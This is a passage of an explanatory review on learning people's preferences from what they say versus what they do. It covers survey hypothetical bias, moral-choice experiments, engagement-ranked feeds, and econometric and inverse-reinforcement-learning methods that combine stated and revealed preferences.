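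Some actions are also much better evidence than an ordinary day of smoking. Suppose 30% of smokers who don't value smoking buy nicotine patches in a given month, but only 2% of those who do. If the observer's model includes addiction, one purchase makes the observer 94% sure that the man doesn't value smoking, almost as sure as two independent statements would. Buying patches is also a less convenient way to please a doctor than making a statement, because patches cost money. Even this evidence depends on having the right model of the man. If the model leaves out addiction, a single day of smoking more than outweighs the purchase.

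The objection that people lose nothing by what they say is weaker when the listener will act on it. Farrell and Rabin note that a statement can carry no direct penalty and still affect what the speaker ends up with. The woman loses nothing by making a remark at dinner, but if she tells the assistant drafting her will to give away half her fortune, she may lose that half. If she wants to keep the money, she has a good reason to say so. This incentive doesn't protect an observer who learns from remarks that people made to impress someone else, or a woman who sincerely overestimates her own generosity.

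Speech can also be informative when the speaker has a limited motive to exaggerate. Farrell and Rabin describe a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which an employee would like to seem somewhat more able than she is. She can't credibly report her exact ability, because the employer would expect her to inflate it. But she can credibly say roughly how able she is, as long as the next higher claim would get her a job she couldn't handle. The stronger her motive to exaggerate, the vaguer her credible claims have to be.

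An observer also can't rely on behaviour that hasn't happened yet. The smoker can buy patches, but the woman at dinner can't give away a fortune she doesn't have. She could give more of her present income, but £100 is a much bigger sacrifice for her now than it would be if she were rich. An observer who accepts only behaviour has to wait until she has money, or guess from what other people did when they got some.

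## How far what people say departs from what they do

An observer who wants to use the woman's remark about her fortune needs to know how often people do what they say they would. Researchers have tested this with smaller stakes, such as shopping money, electric shocks and social media feeds. Many tests give one group a real choice and another group only a description of it. The difference between the groups' responses shows how far what people say differs from what they do, but not whether their words or their actions are closer to what they value.

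### Paying for things

Economists use surveys to ask what people would pay for something that has no market price, such as a clean coastline after an oil spill. They call the difference between stated and actual payments hypothetical bias.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same method to measure stated and actual payments. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35. The mean was 2.6, pulled up by a few extreme results as high as 25. The gap grew with the stated amount. Their model predicts that someone who says $10 will pay about that much, but someone who says $32.50 will pay only about $16.

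Later reviews found a somewhat larger typical gap. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered 131 studies, and Hu told Crane (*In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, 2018) that people said they would spend about twice what they actually spent. Kanya (2019) gives a pooled estimate of 1.79 for this ratio. The gap seems smaller when people are asked how much money they would want for giving something up. *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (2021) examined 86 such results from 21 studies, and most showed no bias or a milder one.

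The gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay also depends on how researchers ask. Some researchers warn people that survey answers tend to be too high, a method called "cheap talk". According to Crane, this cut the gap by 41%. Stressing that honest answers matter cut it by 95%, and asking people how certain they were cut it by 99%. If someone who would really pay £10 says £20, these methods would bring the answer down to about £15.90, £10.50 and £10.10 respectively.

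A lower answer after one of these corrections isn't always a more honest one. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, complain that researchers tend to count anything that lowers the stated amount as a success. For example, warning someone that other people exaggerate might make her suspect that the product is poor, and so change how much she is willing to pay for it.

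### When the answer has consequences

Carson and Groves also reject the idea of hypothetical bias as badly defined. They separate survey questions by whether people think their answers might influence a decision they care about. If people do think so, economic theory treats answering like any other choice and predicts that they will answer in whatever way gets them the result they want. Otherwise, it makes no prediction about what they will say.

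Suppose a company asks the commuter whether she would pay £3 to use a new motorway it may build. She has a reason to say yes even if she is unsure, because she can decide whether to use it once it exists. If the company asks about a motorway already open, she has a reason to say the toll is too high, because saying so might bring the price down. Carson and Groves report that surveys err in both directions. People overstate their interest in new products, but they seem more sensitive to the price of existing products in surveys than in shops.

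Donations show why actual payments can also be a poor measure of value. Someone to whom saving a forest is worth £20 may say in a survey that she would give £40, to encourage the appeal, and then give £5 in the hope that others will pay the rest. Murphy and colleagues assume that actual payments show the true value, which is reasonable for a purchase such as a jar of jam but not when people can leave the payment to others.

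People have much less reason to misreport in a yes-or-no vote on a public project that everyone must pay for if it passes. Carson and Groves cite an experiment by Carson and colleagues in which the share voting yes was the same at any chance above zero that the vote would count, and higher when the chance was zero. Carson and Groves also note that polls taken shortly before elections and referendums predict the results well on average.

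Experimenters can check people's answers if they set what something is worth to each person, for instance by promising her a fixed payment for it. In one such experiment by Philippe Polomé, described by Carson and Groves, about half the people answered truthfully, 41% understated the value and 12% overstated it, so people who misreport don't always exaggerate. This method can't check how much the commuter says she values her time, because nobody can set that value for her.

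### Trips to the wetlands

Azevedo, Herriges and Kling (2000), in *Ask a Hypothetical Question, Get a Valuable Answer?*, tested whether one set of preferences could explain both what people did and what they said. They used a 1997 survey of Iowa residents about visits to wetlands. The 278 households in their analysis had made an average of 8.2 trips that year. They said they would have made an average of 2.7 if each trip had cost more (about $27 more, on average).

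The researchers fitted one demand equation to the actual trips and another to the hypothetical ones. Each equation relates the number of trips to the price of a trip and the household's income. If a household makes *q* trips and would make *b* fewer for each dollar added to the price, the trips are worth this much to it beyond what it pays:

$$\text{surplus} = \frac{q^2}{2b}$$

The less a price rise would put people off, the more they must value the trips. The estimated response to price, *b*, was 0.94 for actual trips and 0.36 for hypothetical ones. The wetlands therefore seemed to be worth about $265 a year to a household based on the hypothetical trips, but only $100 based on the actual ones. Azevedo and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the two equations were the same, because a mismatch this large would occur less than once in a thousand surveys if one set of preferences had produced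 both kinds of data.

They then tested whether people answering the survey had forgotten that their budgets were limited, and whether the researchers had miscalculated what the actual trips cost, but both explanations were inconsistent with the data.

The lower figure is based on behaviour, but it may still be unreliable because nobody observed that behaviour directly. Households reported their past trips from memory, and the researchers estimated the price of each trip from the distance, at 22 cents a mile, and the value of the time spent driving. They found the effect of price largely by comparing households that live near wetlands with those that live further away, and the two groups may differ in other ways. The hypothetical question had the advantage of changing the price for the same household, although the household only imagined the change.

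Azevedo and colleagues conclude that such tests rarely change anyone's mind. Economists who trust behaviour take the mismatch as proof that surveys are unreliable, and those who trust surveys take it as proof that the travel costs are wrong. A third group expects faults in both sources and fits one set of preferences to all the data. In this case, that gives a value of $197.

### Hurting someone for money

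When asked about moral choices, people may say what they think is right instead of what they would do. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them another volunteer was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Participants could pay up to £1 per shock to weaken it, and the full £1 stopped it. At the end, the researchers would multiply the remaining money by a random number up to ten, so it could grow to £200. Each participant met the other volunteer, felt a mild shock and then watched what seemed to be live video of the volunteer's hand. The volunteer was in fact working for the researchers, and the videos were recordings of earlier shocks.

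These participants kept an average of £12.52, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said they would keep an average of £1.53. The researchers also asked 88 people to predict how the real and imagined versions would differ, and 74% expected people to be kinder when the shocks were real.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the question was asked. The real version let people choose an amount 20 times, while the written version asked whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. Someone who would really have kept £12 therefore had no way to say so in the written version. The average and spread of the written answers are exactly what one would get if two people kept all £20 and the other 24 kept nothing.

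A second experiment suggests that the lack of detail also mattered. FeldmanHall and colleagues tested three more detailed versions in which the money and the shocks were still imaginary. The first was a longer written description. In the second, people worked through all 20 decisions on a computer. In the third, they also met the volunteer and felt the sample shock. People kept more money with each step, and those in the third version kept about as much as people did when the money and shocks were real.

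The third group's answers had no consequences for them, yet closely matched real behaviour. The group had only 15 people, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that people can predict their own choices fairly well when they know the situation, and that a one-paragraph description doesn't give them enough information.

It is harder to say whether the kind answers or the selfish choices were closer to what people valued. The short description may have led people to state a principle they sincerely hold but had never had to give up money to follow. A person who keeps £12 while watching someone in pain may later think she did the right thing or be ashamed of it. The study didn't ask participants which choice they would stand by, so it can't separate the preference they acted on from the one they endorse.

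### Shocking one mouse to save five

The gap doesn't always make people look worse. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) put 192 students, one at a time, in a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other one mouse. After 20 seconds, a machine would give the five mice a very painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same choice.

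Of the students who read the description, 34% said they would not press the button, compared with 16% of those in the room who did not press it. The students in the room had nothing to gain by pressing it, so selfishness can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that people misjudge situations they have never been in, or that they answer surveys partly to look good. Doubt may also have contributed, since the students in the room thought, on average, that the shocks were slightly more likely to be fake than real.

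All the students had also answered ten standard dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. A student who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of approval for such sacrifices had 2.14 times the odds of pressing the button on paper. In the room, the figure was 1.35, which is too close to 1 to rule out chance. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that the dilemmas don't predict real behaviour. But the two figures are also too close to each other to rule out chance, so the study doesn't establish that the dilemmas predict choices worse in the room than on paper. Students who approved of sacrifice did have fewer doubts about their decision and feel less uncomfortable.

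Larger studies have since found that people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict their real choices to some extent. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people decided whether a real, painful shock would go to two volunteers or to a third. Their answers to standard dilemmas moderately predicted what they did, although Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the people on the trolley tracks with other participants' $1 bonuses. The choices of 301 people were related to what they had said about imaginary trolleys four or five years earlier.

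Participants in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* also faced the choice a second time, after watching the volunteers receive the first shock, and about a third switched. Bostyn reports that knowing someone's first decision did not help predict the second, so in this case what people had done before was a worse guide to their behaviour than what they said.

These people's explanations suggest that they weren't choosing at random, though an observer who saw only the choices might conclude that they were. Many wanted to share the pain out fairly, and one said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." For such a person, the second choice differs from the first because the state now includes who has already suffered. An observer could in principle work this out from enough choices, but she would first have to think of including past suffering in the state, and she could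 get that idea from a single sentence of explanation.

People who did the same thing also gave different explanations. Some who left the two volunteers to be shocked said they refused to cause harm themselves, while others thought pain is easier to bear in company. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, make a related criticism of research on trolley dilemmas. Psychologists often infer that people who act care about consequences and that people who don't act are following a rule. This inference is valid only if people reason in no other way and never make mistakes.

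### Feeds that learn from clicks

Social media companies have applied the behaviour-only approach to very many people. A feed ranked by engagement shows each user the posts she is most likely to click on, share or reply to, and so treats her behaviour as a measure of what she wants.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based feed chose for users with the newest posts from the accounts those users followed, and asked the users about both. The engagement-based feed showed more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users also didn't prefer the political posts the feed chose for them.

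In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a user who has both impulsive and considered preferences, on a platform that measures only how much she consumes. Suppose that on reflection she values the first three videos of an evening at 2 points each and loses half a point for every one after that. If she stops after three, she is 6 points better off than if she had watched none. If the feed leads her to watch 18 on impulse, she is 1.5 points worse off than if she had watched none, but the platform records six times as much engagement. More viewing can also mean that the videos have improved. Whether it helps or harms her depends on what the platform changed to increase it, which viewing figures alone don't show.

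In this case, what users said seems closer to what they value than what they did. They were judging posts in front of them, so they didn't have to imagine an unfamiliar situation, and it is easy to click on an insult without thinking. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by stated preference, users saw less anger and hostility, but this also risked reinforcing echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already share. Someone may sincerely say that she doesn't want to read her opponents' posts and still value being well informed.

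### Relying on words or deeds alone

Suppose someone says she would pay up to £20 for a lamp that costs £14. A shopping assistant that relies only on what she says would buy it. A more careful assistant might first correct for exaggeration, but the result depends on the correction. Dividing by the median ratio of 1.35 gives £14.80, so it should still buy the lamp. Dividing by the average ratio of 2.6 gives £7.70, so it shouldn't.

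No single correction would work for every kind of question, because the gaps between what people say and what they do don't all go in the same direction. A low rationality parameter for speech wouldn't solve this, since it allows for errors without accounting for their direction.

An assistant that relies only on behaviour would make different mistakes, such as giving the Twitter user more insults and inferring from the shock experiment that people care little about a stranger's pain. An assistant can ask someone about a choice she has never faced, but the shock experiment suggests that it should describe the situation in detail, or let her try a harmless version of it, before relying on her answer.

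## Methods that learn from words and behaviour together

An assistant that learns from both what people say and what they do needs a way to combine the two. Transport economists have had one since Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa published *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). They assumed that the same preferences produce both a traveller's actual choices and her survey answers, but that the answers have errors and biases of their own.

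### One set of preferences, two kinds of data

In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada point out that surveys and records of real trips make up for each other's weaknesses. In the records, time and cost often rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them people mind, and there are no trips on services that don't exist yet. A survey can vary time and cost separately and describe new services, but people may not do what they say.

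Suppose *x_i* lists the measurable features of option *i*, such as minutes and pounds, and θ contains the weight a traveller gives each one. The probabilities that she takes option *i*, and that she says she would, are

$$P_{\text{does}}(i) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot x_i + a_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\theta \cdot x_j + a_j)}, \qquad P_{\text{says}}(i) = \frac{\exp\big(\mu(\theta \cdot x_i + b_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mu(\theta \cdot x_j + b_j)\big)}$$

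Both are softmax choice, with the same weights θ. The constants *a_i* and *b_i* cover whatever the features leave out about each option, and *b_i* also absorbs any bias in the answers towards that option. The number μ works like a rationality parameter for the survey, with the one for real trips fixed at 1, so a μ below 1 means that the answers are noisier than the trips. The economists then look for the values that maximise the sum of the two log-likelihoods:

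$$\log L = \sum_{\text{trips}} \log P_{\text{does}} + \sum_{\text{answers}} \log P_{\text{says}}$$

The survey alone can't reveal μ, because μ appears only multiplied by the weights and constants. Adding the trips makes it possible to separate μ from them. Suppose the commuter's real trips imply that she loses 0.5 points a minute and 1.5 points a pound, while her survey answers imply 0.25 and 0.75. Both weights are half as large in the survey, so μ is 0.5, and a pound is worth three minutes to her in both. If her answers also favour the motorway by a fixed amount at every toll, that amount goes into *b*.

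These corrections can't remove every kind of bias. Suppose her survey answers imply 0.25 points a minute and only 0.375 a pound, so a pound seems worth 1.5 minutes. No single μ fits both weights, and a constant can't help because the mismatch grows with the toll. The estimate then falls between the two sources, nearer to the one with more informative data. An economist could give the survey its own price weight, but then the survey would no longer help measure how much she minds paying.

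The method would carry over to IRL fairly easily. Rawat and Rust show that economists and machine learning researchers use the same softmax probabilities, so an observer could add a term for survey answers to the likelihood of someone's recorded actions.

### Better carriages

Morikawa and colleagues applied the method to a Japanese railway that ran 26 trains a day between two districts. Four of the trains had better carriages, cost no more than the others and were always full, so the researchers couldn't tell from ticket sales how many people would switch to rail if more trains had better carriages. They collected usable answers from 274 rail, 89 bus and 82 car passengers, who ranked the three ways of travelling under various hypothetical timetables.

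Real trips implied that business travellers would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour on the main part of the journey, while the survey implied about 400. The joint estimate was 560. None of these figures is reliable, because the estimated effect of travel time was not statistically significant in any of the three models. The survey estimate also used only answers from bus and car passengers, who may value time differently from train passengers. The estimate of μ was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so the answers seemed about as noisy as the trips.

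The constants for rail and bus differed between the sources too. Morikawa and colleagues estimated them separately and used only those from real trips in their forecasts, because they wanted to predict what people would do. They forecast that running 13 of the better trains a day would raise rail's share of trips from 73.5% to 77.4%. The model reproduced current ridership almost exactly, but this doesn't test the forecast because the constants guarantee the match.

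The forecast depends on how much people like the better carriages, and that estimate comes entirely from the survey. If the passengers exaggerated, the estimate would include the exaggeration. The method can correct a bias only where it has real choices to compare with the answers. It therefore couldn't correct any bias in the answer of the woman who said she would give half her fortune away, because nobody has observed what she does when she has a fortune.

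### Instructions and descriptions

People can also explain what they want in their own words, rather than choosing a survey answer from a short list. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions from descriptions. An instruction, such as "Pick the spotted red mushroom", gives the listener part of a policy, while a description, such as "Blue mushrooms are bad", gives part of the reward function.

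Which is more useful depends on how long the listener will act alone. If the listener will make *H* choices, starting with one the speaker can see, the average value of an utterance *u* is

$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\, U_{\text{now}}(u) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\, U_{\text{later}}(u)$$

Suppose an instruction earns the listener 2 points now and 0.3 at each later patch of mushrooms, while a description earns 1.5 now and 1 at each later patch. The instruction is better for a single choice. Over four choices, the instruction averages 0.73 points per choice and the description 1.13.

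Sumers and colleagues tested this with 99 people who played mushroom guides. Each guide advised 28 tourists. Every tourist was about to visit one patch that the guide could see, and some would also visit up to three that the guide couldn't. The guides knew what each mushroom colour and pattern was worth, and picked one instruction or description from a menu. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions to the rest.

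The researchers then measured how well simulated listeners foraged at new patches after hearing one of these 2,772 messages. A perfect forager would average 1.75 points a patch. A listener that took the messages literally averaged 0.79. A listener that used Bayes' theorem to infer both the values and how far ahead the guide was thinking averaged 0.94. Listeners that assumed the guide was thinking a fixed number of choices ahead averaged 0.83 and 0.91.

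The guides were also more honest than the model predicted. Exaggerating how good spotted mushrooms are can steer a listener better than the truth, but people regularly chose the true description. This is encouraging for learning from speech, though the guides had no reason to flatter themselves. The researchers had also told the guides the values, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can describe their own values.

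### When telling beats showing

People can sometimes teach in words what they can't easily show. In *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people played a game in which a learner had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes worth plus or minus one point. Only the teacher could see what the shapes were worth. Between rounds, some teachers sent chat messages, while others replayed the round as the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learners said what they thought each of the eight kinds of shape was worth.

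In the first experiment, with 416 people, the odds of a right answer were about twice as high for learners whose teachers used words. The advantage grew as the rule became more complex. A teacher can state the rule "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes" in seven words, but a learner who only watches someone collect the shapes has to work out which features matter. Learners who watched tended to settle on rules that were too simple.

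A second experiment, with 568 people, hid the colours, shapes and fillings from some teachers, who could see only where the good objects were. Their messages became much less useful, but their demonstrations were as good as before. Words work well only if both people have the same concepts, whereas a demonstrator just has to do the task. Three quarters of the demonstrations earned the maximum score, so plain IRL's assumption that people simply do the task well would have been right for most of these teachers.

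A precise message can also leave a lot out. In an earlier experiment of this kind, *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers who could chat named the most valuable objects right away but mentioned the worthless ones later or not at all. An observer who heard only the messages would have had little idea how to treat the objects they left out.

### Understanding a request from what surrounds it

An assistant can use someone's actions to work out what her words mean. Suppose a woman puts three plates on a table and asks a robot for the forks and knives. She hasn't said how many, but the plates suggest three of each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an assistant that makes inferences of this kind. It assumes that the person has a goal *g* and a plan π for both of them, acts on the plan, and sometimes describes a few steps of it aloud. The probability of each goal and plan is then

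$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{actions, words}) \propto P(g, \pi) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, \pi)\, P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

where *a_t* is what she does at time *t* and *u_t* is what she says, if anything. The first probability in the product is softmax choice. For the second, the program lists requests that would fit the plan, and a language model estimates how likely someone making each request would be to use her exact words.

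The formula deliberately leaves out the assistant's own actions. Otherwise, an assistant that has stood still so far might treat its inaction as part of the person's plan and conclude that she wants something that needs no help.

The researchers wrote 25 household problems and 30 puzzles in which the person wants one of four gems behind locked doors. The table shows the average probability that the assistant assigned to the true goal.

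| What the assistant used | Gem puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 74% | 63% |
| Words only | 55% | 37% |
| Actions only | 31% | 25% |

Guessing among the four gems would give the true goal a probability of 25%, so actions alone hardly helped in the puzzles, but adding them to the words raised the probability by 19 points. A hundred people who judged the same puzzles gave the true goal 67% on average. The size of the gain depends on the puzzles, because the researchers deliberately made many of the requests ambiguous or incomplete. The assistant also considers every possible goal in turn, which would take too long if there were many goals.

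### Explaining a turn of the wheel

Words can also help explain an action. If a driver steers a semi-autonomous car away from traffic cones, she may also bring it closer to a puddle. A car that learns only from her steering could infer that she wants to drive near puddles. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also uses what the driver says as she steers, such as "Stay far from the cones!"

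A language model first decides which features of the road the sentence is about. For each of these it suggests a change *s* in the feature's weight in the reward function, and gives its confidence in that change. The system treats *s* as a noisy measurement of the change the driver wants, with a variance *v_L* that is small when the confidence is high. It also has a prior centred on no change, with variance *v*₀, which is tiny for features the sentence doesn't concern. If her steering increased the feature by Δ, the most probable change in its weight is

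$$d = \frac{\Delta + s/v_L}{1/v_0 + 1/v_L}$$

If she says nothing, *v_L* is effectively infinite and the change is *v*₀Δ, which is the usual rule for learning from physical corrections. If she mentions only the cones, the weight for puddles barely changes because its *v*₀ is tiny.

In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, the system cut the error in the inferred reward function by over 70% compared with learning from corrections alone or combining corrections and words by simpler rules. In user studies, people found the system easier to understand and preferred the behaviour it learned.

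*Masked IRL* (2025) similarly uses words and demonstrations to clarify each other, but learns one reward function that covers many people's preferences. It uses maximum entropy IRL to fit this function to demonstrations labelled with spoken or written commands. A language model can also supply the candidate goals. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, it writes them as programs, but the evidence for choosing between them comes from demonstrations.

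### Adding comparisons to demonstrations

A person can also answer questions about options she never takes. The commuter who always drives through town reveals only that a pound is worth at least two minutes to her. Suppose the observer asks whether she would rather take the motorway or a free ring road that takes 40 minutes. The motorway loses her 3*w* + 20 points, so if she prefers it, *w* is below 6.7. Together with her trips, that answer puts *w* between 2 and 6.7. In the framework of Jeon and colleagues, this comparison is a choice between two trajectories, so the observer can multiply the probability of her answer by that of her actual trips.

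In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use comparisons to learn what a value such as sustainability means on the road, and then use demonstrations, in this case each driver's trips, to learn how much weight she gives it. In their example, a short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. She therefore takes the motorway, even though the city route is more efficient and she cares more about efficiency.

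To predict this, the system needs to know how much better each route is, not just which is better. The comparisons therefore come with a number:

$$y = \frac{\exp A(\tau)}{\exp A(\tau) + \exp A(\tau')}$$

*A* is how well a trajectory serves the value, so *y* is 0.69 when the motorway is compared with the city route on sustainability. A neural network learns rewards that reproduce these numbers, and maximum entropy IRL then finds each driver's weights.

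The researchers tested the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in part of Shanghai's road network. Using the learned meanings and weights, it correctly predicted which of two random trajectories an agent would prefer in at least 99% of cases for the firefighters and 95% for the drivers. But it didn't always find the right weights. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also save fuel, so both sets of weights lead to the same routes. This is another example of partial identifiability, and it could matter if the driver bought an electric car, because the two sets of weights might then lead to different routes.

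These results show what the method can do with ideal data. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues calculated the comparisons from the true rewards, and in the second stage they gave the algorithm each agent's exact policy instead of a sample of trips. They also assume that everyone agrees on what each value means, and say they still have to test the method on real sequential decisions.

### When the two disagree

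The designers of each method chose what it does when words and behaviour conflict.

| Method | What it does in a conflict | Who supplied the data |
|---|---|---|
| Morikawa and colleagues | Compromises on the weights, and uses the constants from real trips for forecasts | Real travellers, whose trips and answers gave different estimates |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Multiplies the probabilities, as if both came from one plan | Scripted people whose requests fitted their plans |
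| Abi Nader and colleagues | Gives the words more weight when the language model is more confident | Simulated users, and real people in user studies |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Has no rule, because comparisons define the values and behaviour sets their weights | Simulated agents with consistent data |

Multiplying the probabilities of a person's words and actions works well when a request is vague, but if the words and actions really conflict, the method can only treat the conflict as noise. For example, if someone asks for help to stop smoking and then reaches for a cigarette, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant cannot represent a person who sincerely wants to stop but acts otherwise.

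The rule of Abi Nader and colleagues has a different weakness. It gives a sentence more weight when the language model is more confident, even if the speaker doesn't mean it. For example, suppose a driver says "Stay away from the cones" while steering one unit closer to them, and the language model suggests raising the weight on distance by 2. With *v*₀ = 1, a confident model (*v_L* = 0.1) raises the weight by 1.7, and an unsure one (*v_L* = 10) lowers it by 0.7. But the confidence measures only how precisely the sentence specifies a change, so it can't distinguish a man who wants to quit smoking from one who says so clearly just to please his doctor.

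Of these four studies, only the railway one reports estimates from real people whose words and behaviour pointed to different preferences. Its rule for the constants is sensible for forecasting, but the data don't support it over the alternative. Suppose a smoker's purchases and survey answers agree about how much price matters to him, but his purchases give smoking a constant of +2 and his answers give it −1. At equal prices, he would smoke on 88% of occasions according to his purchases and 27% according to his answers. The joint likelihood is the same whether the economist treats the answers or the purchases as biased. Someone forecasting cigarette sales should use the constant from his purchases. An assistant that used it to do his shopping would buy cigarettes despite his stated wish to quit, but one that used the constant from his answers might refuse him cigarettes he really wants.
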